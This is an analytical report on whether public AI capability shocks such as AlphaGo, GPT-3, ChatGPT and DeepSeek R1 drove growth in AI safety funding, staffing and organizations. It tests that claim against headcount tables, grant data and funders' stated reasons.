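# Capability shocks and the growth of AI safety funding, staff and attention

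## What counts as a capability shock and how the safety field's growth is measured

AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The field includes technical researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as their makers intend and how to test them for dangerous abilities, and policy staff, who work on laws, standards and international agreements. The field is small. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put the total at about 1,100 people, up from his 2022 estimate of about 400.

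A common explanation for this growth is that it comes in bursts. An AI system publicly does something that most observers thought was years off, as when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, or when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Money, recruits and political attention then flow into safety work. This explanation is plausible, and some funders give a version of it, but it needs checking because the field was already growing before most of these events and some of its donors were getting richer at the same time. Checking it requires a definition of a capability shock that doesn't depend on the response to it, a usable measure of growth, and a way to connect the two.

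### Shocks, incidents, warnings and wealth

A capability shock is a public event that suddenly convinces many people that AI can do more than they thought, or will be able to sooner than they expected. This excludes results that a company is still keeping secret and large improvements that everybody had predicted.

AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) collects several related terms. A "warning shot" is a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of human extinction or collapse by making people worry about the next catastrophe. A "fire alarm" creates common knowledge that it is time to act and that doing so is socially acceptable. A "warning sign" is any event that raises concern about such a risk, whether or not it does damage. A "Sputnik moment" comes when people agree that they must do something, typically because a rival country has an ability that theirs lacks. Nearly all of these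 definitions include people's reactions, so an event that worried nobody could not be a warning sign. If a capability shock had to move people to act, every shock would produce a response by definition. The definition used here therefore includes beliefs about AI but not the actions that may follow, which leaves open whether anyone gives money, changes jobs or passes a law. The safety response is whatever people then add to AI safety.

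An incident differs from a capability shock, though one event can be both. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* separates incidents, in which AI leads to actual harm, from hazards, which are potential dangers. The full definition, which beSpacific quotes, covers direct and indirect harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. In the cases that follow, "incident" also includes near misses, which are closer to the OECD's hazards. Incidents are kept separate from displays of ability because people can react to harm without changing their minds about AI. For example, a company that suffers a break-in by AI agents may only improve its security.

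The effects of harmful incidents and displays of capability can be hard to separate in practice. AI Impacts lists the same rise in opposition to genetically modified crops, by double digits in many European countries between 1996 and 1999, under two different events. One was mad cow disease, which reached humans in Britain in 1995 and killed people. The other was Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, which appeared in 1997 and hurt nobody. Neither had much to do with modified crops, and the dates alone don't show how much of the rise, if any, each event caused.

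A warning by experts also differs, because it tells the public what knowledgeable people believe without demonstrating anything. It works only as far as the public trusts those experts. Warnings often come soon after a shock, which makes them hard to classify, because they are part of the reaction and may also cause what happens next.

A capability shock also differs from a wealth effect, in which donors give more because they have become richer, whatever they believe about AI. The forecast *AI safety philanthropic capital* shows how large the wealth effect could be. Its core result includes only two sources of future money, the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI and the fortunes of the founders of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In its main scenario, both become much easier to turn into cash in 2028, so giving could jump in a year when nobody learned anything new about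 AI. The two effects can overlap, since a startling new model can raise the value of AI companies and so enrich the people who fund safety. How much money arrives this way depends on share prices and on whether the newly rich choose this cause over others.

### Four tests

Every case that follows faces the same four tests: timing, stated reason, trend and duration.

Timing means that the decision to give, hire or legislate came after the event. The date of an announcement can mislead, because a research group that opens in March may have raised its money the previous autumn. The date of the event can also be unclear. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and machine-learning specialists noticed at once. The general public did not notice until 27 January, by which time DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's American store and the chipmaker Nvidia had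 lost roughly $590 billion of market value in a single day. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) therefore dates the event to the 27th. A grantmaker who reads research papers would have learned of R1's importance about a week before a senator who reads newspapers.

Even when a capability shock has a precise date, it is hard to tell how much of the reaction it caused. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that other important news fell in the same days as R1. Market commentators also traced part of the reaction to claims about how cheaply DeepSeek had trained the model, rather than to what it could do. Economists try to limit the problem by studying prices in a narrow window. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) tracks share prices and US Treasury yields from 15 days before each model release, and repeats the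 bond estimates with controls for market volatility and news sentiment. Foundations and parliaments take months to decide, so measuring a safety response requires a longer window, which lets in more unrelated news.

The test of stated reason is therefore whether the people who made the decision named the event as a reason for it. Public concern about climate change rose soon after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 10 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989, but AI Impacts judges the two mostly unrelated. Someone's own explanation is better evidence than a sequence of dates, but people give several reasons at once and choose reasons that suit their audience. Coefficient Giving, known until recently as Open Philanthropy, is the largest donor in AI safety. In its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking gives two main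 reasons for spending more. One is that powerful AI now seems closer, because of rapid progress, AI that writes software, the revenue of AI companies and daily experience of using the systems. The other is that a wave of new donor money may be coming and the field should be ready for it. The first reason supports the idea that advances in AI move funders, although it doesn't refer to a particular release. The second is a wealth effect that has not happened yet.

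The trend test, the easiest one to forget, is whether the field grew more than its growth in earlier years would predict. A field that grows by 21% a year, the rate McAleese fits to technical safety staff, doubles in a little over three and a half years without any shock. At that rate, a doubling in the four years after a famous release is not by itself evidence that the release sped up growth.

Duration is whether the growth lasted. A reasonable test is whether the new money, staff or institution is still there, and still above the old trend, two years after the event. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from the funding platform Manifund, includes a case that shows why this matters.

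In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, set up an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. The fund distributed most of the money in 2024 and 2025, named no new grantees in 2026, and now appears to be winding down. Its timing suggests it was a response to ChatGPT, but it does not count as lasting growth. It is too early to tell whether any growth that follows the events of 2026 will last.

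### What each measure misses

Grant funding is the quickest measure to change, since a donor can decide in weeks. It leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, and announced money may never be paid. The Navigation Fund, a foundation of the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but according to Manifund, the money seems not to have materialized.

Staff numbers come closer to what people mean by the size of a field. The usual unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), so two people who each spend half their week on safety count as one. Staff numbers lag because hiring takes time, and they depend heavily on who counts as working on safety. New organizations are easier to date, but counting them gives a one-person project the same weight as a government institute with fifty researchers.

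Applications to training programmes are an early sign of interest but can badly overstate the field's growth. *AI safety undervalues founders* reports that applications from would-be fellows to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, grow 1.8-fold a year, while the number of researchers who end up at work grows only 1.25-fold. Over three years, those rates would multiply applications by almost six and researchers by about two. MATS rejects most of the extra applicants. The discussion under the essay puts its acceptance rate at 33% in summer 2022 and 4.3% more recently, or about 7% on a narrower count of applicants. A surge in applications is therefore good evidence that more people want to enter the field, but weak evidence of how many it can take in.

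Public attention is the loosest measure. The Bluesky study found posts about R1 by searching for "deepseek" and "deep seek". This search works well for tracking when people talked about the model, but it doesn't distinguish people who feared losing control of AI from people who had just lost money on Nvidia stock.

### McAleese's headcount

The most useful source on staff numbers is a pair of tables that McAleese published in 2025, one for technical organizations and one for the rest, mostly policy and advocacy groups. He estimated each organization's staff after looking at its team page, LinkedIn profile and published work, and he describes the estimates as intuitive guesses.

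He estimated that there were about 300 technical FTEs and 100 policy FTEs in 2022, and about 600 and 500 in 2025. Over those three years, technical staff doubled, growing about 26% a year, and policy staff grew fivefold, or about 71% a year. But the curve he fits to the technical data from 2010 to 2025 rises by only 21% a year, and his figure for policy is about 30%.

Part of the difference comes from how McAleese reconstructs the past. He gives each organization its 2025 size in every year since its founding. His table lists Google DeepMind with 30 technical safety FTEs and a founding date of 2010, so his graph shows 30 people doing safety research there in 2010. When a reader objected that the 2015 total of about 50 was too high and that he could recall 30 at most, McAleese agreed and attributed the error to this method. His 2022 version assumed that each group had grown steadily from one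 person to its size at the time, which is also a guess but a more natural one.

This is a serious flaw for studying shocks, because under the 2025 method only a new organization can make the total rise. If Anthropic had hired twenty safety researchers in the month after ChatGPT's release, the graph would show them arriving in 2021, the year Anthropic was founded. The graph therefore doesn't show when existing organizations hire more people, which is probably the fastest way for a field to react.

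Readers can use the tables to see how much the method matters. The carried-back method's total for 2022 is the combined staff of every group founded in 2022 or earlier.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, separate estimates | about 300 | about 600 | 26% |
| Technical, sizes carried back | 386 | 604 | 16% |
| Policy, separate estimates | about 100 | about 500 | 71% |
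| Policy, sizes carried back | 294 | 489 | 18% |

Depending on the method, policy staff grew by 71% or 18% a year, but neither figure is right. The 18% figure comes from counting everyone whom GovAI or the Ada Lovelace Institute employed in 2025 as already there in 2022. The 71% figure comes from comparing a count of researchers in 2022 with a broader count in 2025 that includes advocacy groups and 50 people at the European AI Office. McAleese gives one other sign of rapid growth, which is that the number of researchers using the label "AI governance" on their Google Scholar profiles rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025. However, adding a label takes little effort, and researchers' choice of labels follows fashion.

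The data allow one rough test of whether ChatGPT and its successors pushed the field above its earlier growth trend. McAleese's 2022 model gives 484 technical FTEs for 2025, while his new tables list 604. The excess of 120 is consistent with such a push, but some of it comes from older organizations that the 2022 list missed.

Other readers thought the count was too low. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group with 10 FTEs in the table, put the real number there at about 18. He also argued that McAleese had counted only staff at organizations that call themselves AI safety organizations. That misses many Chinese groups and academics who do the same work under another name; the technical table has one research group at a Chinese university. McAleese accepted the point about academics. Another commenter noticed that his estimates for past years keep going up, from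 fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016 to more than 100, and suggested that the present figure might be too low by 50 to 100%. The count can also be too high. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which has 25 FTEs in the policy table, guessed that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very powerful AI.

There is no reason to expect the missing people to be a constant share of the field, so omitting them may distort growth rates as well as totals. For example, the tables leave out professors who turn to safety after a shock without joining a safety organization, and these are the kind of recruits the claim is about.

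### Foundings by year

McAleese's revised tables give organizations' founding dates and their staff sizes in 2025. The following counts use the founding dates and include Apart Research once, although an earlier edition listed it twice.

| Year | Technical groups | Their FTEs | Policy groups | Their FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5 | 52 | 2 | 35 |
| 2017 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 30 |
| 2018 | 2 | 24 | 4 | 68 |
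| 2019 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 30 |
| 2020 | 3 | 20 | 2 | 15 |
| 2021 | 9 | 110 | 2 | 26 |
| 2022 | 14 | 122 | 4 | 41 |
| 2023 | 10 | 136 | 7 | 88 |
| 2024 | 15 | 83 | 11 | 96 |

Some of the founding dates are doubtful. OpenAI is listed under 2016 but announced itself in December 2015. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, is listed under 2023 but began earlier as a team inside the Alignment Research Center. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is listed under 2000 in the technical table and 2024 in the policy table. It is often unclear what a founding date would mean for a professor's research group. The dates are therefore too uncertain to support an argument based on a difference of two or three organizations.

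The number of new technical groups rose from 3 in 2020 to 9 in 2021 and 14 in 2022. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so a group founded that year could have been a response to it only if it started in the last month. The number of new groups fell to 10 in 2023 and recovered to 15 in 2024. In total, 23 technical groups date from 2021 and 2022 and 25 from 2023 and 2024, so ChatGPT's release barely shows in the founding counts.

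This counts against the simple explanation, at least on the technical side. The steep growth needs another cause, which could be an earlier shock, such as OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020, richer donors, or the ordinary growth of a young field. Founding dates are not enough to determine which. McAleese's list probably also understates the early growth, because a search in 2025 will more easily find groups that survived than groups that started in 2021 and folded.

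ChatGPT may still have had a large effect on hiring, which the data in this table don't cover. People who wanted to work on safety in 2023 had more places to apply to than in 2020, and joining an existing group is easier than starting one.

Policy groups followed quite a different pattern, with six founded in 2021 and 2022 and eighteen in the next two years. That timing fits well with a response to ChatGPT's release. Governments account for much of the increase, since the British and American AI safety institutes and the European AI Office employ 85 of the 184 full-time-equivalent policy staff at the later groups.

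### Two figures for one funder

Estimates of AI safety funding can differ widely, even though donors keep accounts. McAleese found $63.6 million in AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy in public grant data for 2024. The organization, now called Coefficient Giving, reports committing $168 million that year, more than two and a half times as much, across technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training, fellowships and other work to bring new people into the field).

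Scope explains some of the gap, because McAleese was looking for work on the risks of advanced AI and may have left out security or training grants that the funder includes. The public database is also incomplete. Manifund found no entry in it for a $160 million grant that Coefficient had announced months earlier. The 2025 total for one of Coefficient's funds fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million within two weeks, so grants also seem to change date or category after publication. The published numbers are not enough to work out how much of the 2024 gap comes from scope and how much from missing entries.

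A three-year grant can be counted as a commitment in full in the year it is approved, although the staff it pays for arrive over several years. A jump in commitments after a shock may therefore be real but look much bigger than the growth in work that follows.

Mixing sources can distort estimates of growth. Comparing McAleese's figure for 2024 with the funder's own figure of $351 million for 2025 would suggest that giving grew five and a half times in a year, but it only doubled in the funder's own series.

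## AlphaGo and the institutions founded in 2015 and 2016

On 27 January 2016, the AI lab Google DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten a professional player at the board game Go. Go had long been difficult for computers. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) explained that there are far too many possible lines of play to search and that it is hard to tell from the board who is winning. AlphaGo addressed both problems with neural networks, programs that learn patterns from data. Its "policy networks" picked out promising moves, and its "value networks" estimated which side a position favoured. AlphaGo used both in a search through simulated games, so it didn't have to examine every possible move.

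Silver and his colleagues reported that AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. According to their paper, people had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away. The South Korean champion Lee Sedol was still confident that he could beat the program "at least this time", according to AFP's *Game over?* (2016), but he lost four games out of five in March 2016.

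The result surprised specialists, but it is less clear how much it should have. The estimate that such a win was a decade away appears in DeepMind's own paper, and DeepMind had an interest in making the win look large. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), thought it debatable whether AlphaGo was a major leap, given the investment and hardware behind it (*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). His decisions are a good place to look for any effect AlphaGo had on AI safety funding.

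### The order of events

AlphaGo played Fan Hui in October 2015, but DeepMind didn't announce the result until 27 January 2016. A capability shock has to be public, so this one dates from the announcement. Most of the dates below come from Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, a secondary source. Some of the exact days may be wrong, but the overall order is clear.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
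| January 2015 | The Future of Life Institute (FLI) holds a conference in Puerto Rico and publishes an open letter |
| First half of 2015 | FLI invites research proposals, backed by $10 million from Elon Musk |
| August 2015 | Open Philanthropy adds $1.2 million |
| September 2015 | Open Philanthropy reports that it has raised the priority of AI risk |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo beats Fan Hui |
| December 2015 | The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence launches, and OpenAI's founders announce the company |
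| 27 January 2016 | DeepMind announces the win over Fan Hui |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| April and May 2016 | Open Philanthropy makes AI risk a major priority for the year |
| June 2016 | Six researchers publish "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" |
| August 2016 | The Center for Human-Compatible AI opens at Berkeley |
| September 2016 | Technology companies announce the Partnership on AI |

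*Superintelligence* argues that a machine much smarter than people could pursue goals that conflict with human interests, possibly causing extinction. The open letter was milder, calling for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". Its signatories included the physicist Stephen Hawking and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. GiveWell, the charity evaluator then running Open Philanthropy, couldn't tell how many signatories were worried about losing control of AI. Its *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) notes that this concern was one of many in the research priorities attached to the letter.

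By the time the public heard about AlphaGo, the field already had this book, a $10 million grants programme, a new research centre in Cambridge and OpenAI, whose funders had committed $1 billion, so AlphaGo's win can't have caused any of them.

Four developments came after the Lee Sedol match and so pass the timing test, but at least three of them are closely connected. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who helped write "Concrete Problems", had been advising Open Philanthropy on how soon very powerful AI might arrive. Open Philanthropy also gave the Berkeley centre $5.6 million in the month it opened. Russell, who leads the centre, was already expressing concerns similar to Bostrom's before AlphaGo played Fan Hui. Counting Open Philanthropy's decision, the paper and the centre as three separate reactions to AlphaGo would exaggerate the evidence.

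The Partnership on AI, whose members included Google and Facebook, is the most plausible example of a separate response to AlphaGo. The companies announced it six months after the Lee Sedol match. That timing is consistent with a reaction to AlphaGo, but equally consistent with a reaction to the open letter or to the companies' own progress.

### Why Open Philanthropy chose AI risk

Karnofsky started out as a sceptic. In 2012 he published a long critique of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then one of the few organizations working on AI safety. He had noticed that hardly any computer scientists endorsed MIRI's arguments, and he assumed they had good objections they hadn't bothered to write down.

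In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, written later in 2016, Karnofsky described how his view of AI risk changed. The foundation began a brief investigation of the subject in January 2014, and by June he hoped to make it a priority. *Superintelligence* then influenced him more than anything else. He had skimmed the book before its release and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, but it got a great deal of favourable attention. Russell agreed with its central concern, and Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing. The Puerto Rico conference strengthened his impression that the experts had no decisive objection.

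He was persuaded mainly by how people responded to an argument, rather than by a machine doing something new. Advances in AI also played a part, because he was learning about deep learning, the training of large neural networks, and about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. During 2015 he also changed his mind about how soon the most powerful systems might arrive. His account of how his views on AI changed doesn't mention AlphaGo.

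The foundation head's own account isn't conclusive, because someone in that position may prefer to present a decision as the product of long study. But GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015), published on 17 September, before AlphaGo played Fan Hui, reported that the foundation had already raised the priority of AI risk and was considering a full-time hire for it.

Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* names that hire as Daniel Dewey, working full-time on AI risk, with Karnofsky and a colleague also giving it significant time. Open Philanthropy published the plan on 29 April 2016, about six weeks after the Lee Sedol match, so the dates alone could easily make it look like a reaction to AlphaGo.

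A week later, Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the case for the decision under the foundation's three usual criteria:

- Importance: he put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more. By this he meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
- Neglectedness: Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private donor on that scale.
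- Tractability: conversations with researchers had convinced him that there was useful technical work to do already.

AlphaGo is mostly relevant to the first of these, where it was one example among several. Karnofsky listed it alongside progress in recognizing images, transcribing speech and playing Atari video games, all of which came before the public knew about AlphaGo. In a standard image-recognition contest, the best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained human's 5.1%. On a common speech test, transcription errors fell from about 24% to about 8% between 2011 and 2015.

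The evidence therefore supports a weaker form of the claim that advances in AI bring in safety money. Deep learning helped persuade the foundation, but its results had accumulated over five years, and Karnofsky learned what they meant from researchers he knew. He admitted that relying on them was risky, because his closest advisers were friends and he might be in an "echo chamber".

AlphaGo may have had more effect on the researchers. In the couple of months before May 2016, the foundation asked to speak with 35 of them, seeking out likely critics, and spoke with 25. It met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected. The recent Lee Sedol match could have softened opinion, but so could *Superintelligence* and the open letter. A few prominent researchers who might have been very sceptical also declined to talk.

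### The problem of past false alarms

Karnofsky also had to answer the obvious objection that AI researchers had predicted rapid progress before and been wrong. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser reviewed this history in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016) and concluded that excitement about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. Some early researchers believed that a machine able to play great chess would reveal the principles behind all intelligence. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, and the machine that did it could do very little else.

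This history is a good reason to be careful about what a win at Go proves. But Muehlhauser also found that later writers had exaggerated the early optimism. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50 years. A second boom, in the early 1980s, mostly involved commercial programs for narrow tasks.

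Karnofsky concluded that there had been at least one real false alarm and that Open Philanthropy might well have believed it at the time. He thought researchers had been fairly cautious since the 1970s, so their forecasts deserved some discount but not a large one. But one or two episodes are too few to show how often such forecasts fail, and a foundation that might well have believed the optimists of the 1960s has limited grounds for trusting its own judgement in 2016. He also argued that the bet was worth making at odds of 10%, even if it later looked foolish, so by his reasoning the foundation didn't need a dramatic event to justify the spending.

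### Who paid for the growth

The most detailed funding figures for these years come from Sebastian Farquhar, who published them in early 2017 on the blog of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). He counted the budgets of organizations working explicitly to reduce the risk of human extinction or similar catastrophe from superintelligent machines. Where he could, he assigned money to the year an organization spent it, so that large multi-year grants would not appear all at once. The figures are in millions of dollars.

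| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research at non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Technical research at companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical research at universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics, outreach and rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.26 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |

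AI safety spending grew by 87% in 2015, before the public knew about AlphaGo, and by 100% in 2016. Farquhar forecast that growth would slow to 39% in 2017. Spending was already close to doubling annually before AlphaGo, although one year of earlier growth is weak evidence of a trend.

In 2014 almost all AI safety funding went to MIRI and to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Much of the growth in 2016 came from decisions made the year before. University research accounts for $1.22 million of the $3.28 million increase in 2016, and most of that $1.22 million came from the FLI grants, which Musk and Open Philanthropy had paid for in 2015. Farquhar assumed that the recipients spent nothing in 2015 and 37% of their money in 2016, because universities are slow to pass grants on. This delay therefore accounts for part of the increase in 2016, the year of AlphaGo.

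Companies added another $0.9 million. Farquhar valued each company researcher at roughly $300,000 a year, far more than most non-profits paid. Several researchers moved from non-profits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI, which raised the spending total without adding anyone to the field. At the end of 2016, he estimated that DeepMind had three or four full-time-equivalent safety researchers, most of whom had arrived very recently, and that OpenAI and Google Brain, another Google lab, had between 0.5 and 1.5. OpenAI's $1 billion in commitments was for building AI, and very little of it had reached safety research.

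These numbers are rough. Farquhar writes that strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, but his table implies 61%. A chart heading gives the 2017 forecast as $10.5 million, which differs from the table's figure partly because the chart includes an assumed $1 million for the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organization that the table leaves out.

Spending can also overstate how much new work took place. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviewed the 37 projects that the FLI programme funded. The foundation thought that eight grants had gone to people who would probably have done similar work anyway. It had also become more worried about researchers who describe their existing work as safety research to win a grant. But it thought that thirteen projects were either likely to help the field grow or promising enough that it might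 have funded them itself.

If AlphaGo had brought new donors into the field, they should have started to appear by 2017. Dewey (2017) wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* that public attention to very powerful AI had increased. He had thought other funders might follow, but few had, and he considered the field about as neglected as before.

### The funding gap expected in 2018

Farquhar warned that the grants supporting the FLI researchers and the Future of Humanity Institute would end in 2018, which could create a "funding cliff". He added that other funding might become available in time.

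Open Philanthropy's new AI safety grants fell in 2018, but organizations still had money from 2017 to spend. The foundation's 2017 grants, as Timelines Wiki lists them, total about $40 million. Its 2018 grants with stated amounts total about $1 million, and it also paid for fellowships for seven researchers. A single grant to OpenAI made up $30 million of the 2017 total, and several other grants covered more than one year. MIRI, for example, received $3.75 million to spend over three years.

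Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also gave about $5 million in December 2017 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative's grants programme, which supported individual researchers in autumn 2018. In January 2019, Open Philanthropy awarded $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University. The field as a whole probably avoided a gap in spending, but Farquhar's series doesn't extend to 2018, so there is no direct comparison. Some of the small university projects may still have ended when their FLI grants did, because much of the new money went to larger centres.

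Cryptocurrency wealth helped keep the field going. Prices soared in 2017, and people who had become rich from cryptocurrency gave to AI safety organizations. MIRI later failed to match its 2017 fundraiser and named cryptocurrency prices as a possible reason.

The institutions lasted, and McAleese's 2025 tables still list both the Leverhulme Centre and the Berkeley centre. But soon fewer new groups started, and only one technical group dates from 2017.

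### China's plan of July 2017

AlphaGo may have had a larger effect on governments that wanted to build AI. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. In July, China's State Council published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Some commentators have called the matches China's Sputnik moment.

The dates make it more plausible that the 2016 match prompted China's national AI plan than that the 2017 match did. Two months is very little time to draft a national plan and get ministries to agree on it, so officials had probably started before Ke Jie lost. They also had other reasons to act, since deep learning had been improving for years and the White House had published a strategic plan for AI research in October 2016. AlphaGo could have made the subject more urgent for Chinese leaders, but the dates can't show whether they would have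 adopted a similar plan without it. The plan was mainly a programme for developing AI, so even a proven link to AlphaGo would be evidence that a capability shock can speed up AI development, but little evidence about whether it brings money into safety.

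## GPT-3 and the new safety organizations of 2020 to 2022

OpenAI published its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, shortly before the number of new technical safety groups jumped in 2021 and 2022. But cryptocurrency and technology share prices also rose sharply in these years, and several of the field's donors became much richer.

### What GPT-3 showed

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its "loss" measures how bad the predictions are. In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported that the loss falls in a regular way as a model grows. For a model with enough training data, they found that

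$L = (N_c / N)^{0.076}$

where $L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and $N_c$ is a constant. Each doubling of the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. That is a small gain, but it held from models with under a thousand parameters up to models with 1.5 billion.

Performance followed similar curves as data and computing power increased, while details of a model's design, such as its depth, hardly mattered. A company could therefore expect to get a better model just by spending more. According to the exponents in the paper, a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about five times larger and train it on about twice as much text. Kaplan and his colleagues knew the curves had to flatten eventually, but they saw no sign of it.

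GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as the largest model in the scaling study, so it was a test of these predictions far outside the range of the original data. The formula implies that such an increase cuts the loss by about 30%, but it doesn't predict what a model with that loss will be able to do. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) ran GPT-3 and seven smaller versions on dozens of tests. On most of them, performance rose fairly smoothly with size.

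GPT-3 could also learn a new task from a few examples typed into its prompt. Earlier models usually needed extra training on thousands of examples for each task. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions correctly with no examples and 71.2% with several. The second score matched or beat those of models trained specifically for the test that also had to answer without looking anything up. The benefit of examples often grew with model size, which suggested that larger models were better at learning from them. GPT-3 still did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

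### A shock to a small audience

Most researchers were unimpressed at first. The pseudonymous writer Gwern noted in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper without a blog post or press campaign and that it attracted remarkably little interest. Two years later, Gwern (2022) recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that many specialists had considered it absurd to train a model more than 100 times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2, for moderate gains on standard tests. Opinion changed in the months after the paper's release, once OpenAI let a limited number of people try GPT-3.

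The results meant more to people who were already watching the scaling curves. Gwern had expected the gains to shrink before models reached 100 billion parameters. He also put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million, cheap for a government or a large company, so there was room for much larger models. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports a similar reaction at a workshop on GPT-3, where participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data, and several expected the trend to continue.

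But even people who followed language models closely disagreed. The essay *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that bigger models would have wonderful uses but would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, wasn't already. Some enthusiasts erred the other way, expecting Google and its rivals to start projects 100 times larger within months. Nine months later, no company had announced one.

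GPT-3 was therefore a capability shock only for a small audience. It could still have had a large effect on AI safety, because the field was so small that a few dozen people changing their plans could have made a visible difference. McAleese counted only about 400 people in the field two years later.

### EleutherAI's attempt to copy GPT-3

The clearest response to GPT-3 came within two months, in July 2020, when a group on the chat platform Discord set out to build a similar model and give it away. The group, mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, called itself EleutherAI, after the Greek word for liberty.

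EleutherAI (2021) recalled in a light-hearted anniversary post that one member, Connor Leahy, had free access to powerful Google chips when the group began, and that the pandemic had left everyone with little else to do. The group also wrote that safety research had been a primary motivation from the start. By then, however, outsiders had repeatedly questioned whether releasing such a model was safe, so the group had a reason to emphasize this motive.

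EleutherAI's safety argument for releasing a model depended on scaling. In a separate post, it argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, because the paper showed how simple the model was to build. If the scaling laws held, anyone with enough money could build one. It also argued that safety researchers needed to look inside large models because some abilities appeared only at larger sizes. The members thought a model of GPT-3's size was safe enough to release, but they would have withheld a vastly larger one.

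The weakness of this argument is that a free model helps everyone who wants to build AI, whether or not they care about safety. EleutherAI's work contributed as much to AI development as to safety. Still, it brought at least one new person into the safety field. Shivanshu Purohit, an engineer, wrote in the anniversary post that the group had led him to focus on AI safety for the first time.

Rich donors had little to do with EleutherAI's founding. Its members were volunteers, and the cloud company CoreWeave agreed to lend them chips without charging them. EleutherAI is therefore the best evidence that GPT-3 itself, rather than a rise in donors' wealth, could lead people to start a new organization.

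### Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

Anthropic's founders helped make GPT-3, so they knew what it could do before outsiders did and can't have been reacting to its public release. Dario Amodei, Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Jack Clark all co-wrote the GPT-3 paper before co-founding Anthropic. Amodei had also guided the scaling-law study.

Amodei told Fortune (2023) that the group's convictions formed "in the wake of making GPT-2 and GPT-3". According to an earlier Fortune article (2023), the company was founded on the principle that language models become far more capable as developers add computing power, so developers must design them for safety from the beginning. In an interview reported by NDTV, Amodei traced his own belief in scaling to GPT-2 in 2019, before GPT-3 confirmed it.

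He also told NDTV that he left partly because, although his group had begun to persuade some people at OpenAI, he didn't feel that they had fully accepted the group's vision. This disagreement explains the departure better than scaling does. OpenAI had paid for GPT-3, so a belief in larger models was hardly a reason to leave. Scaling made the question of how to develop AI more urgent, and the founders no longer trusted OpenAI to answer it the way they wanted.

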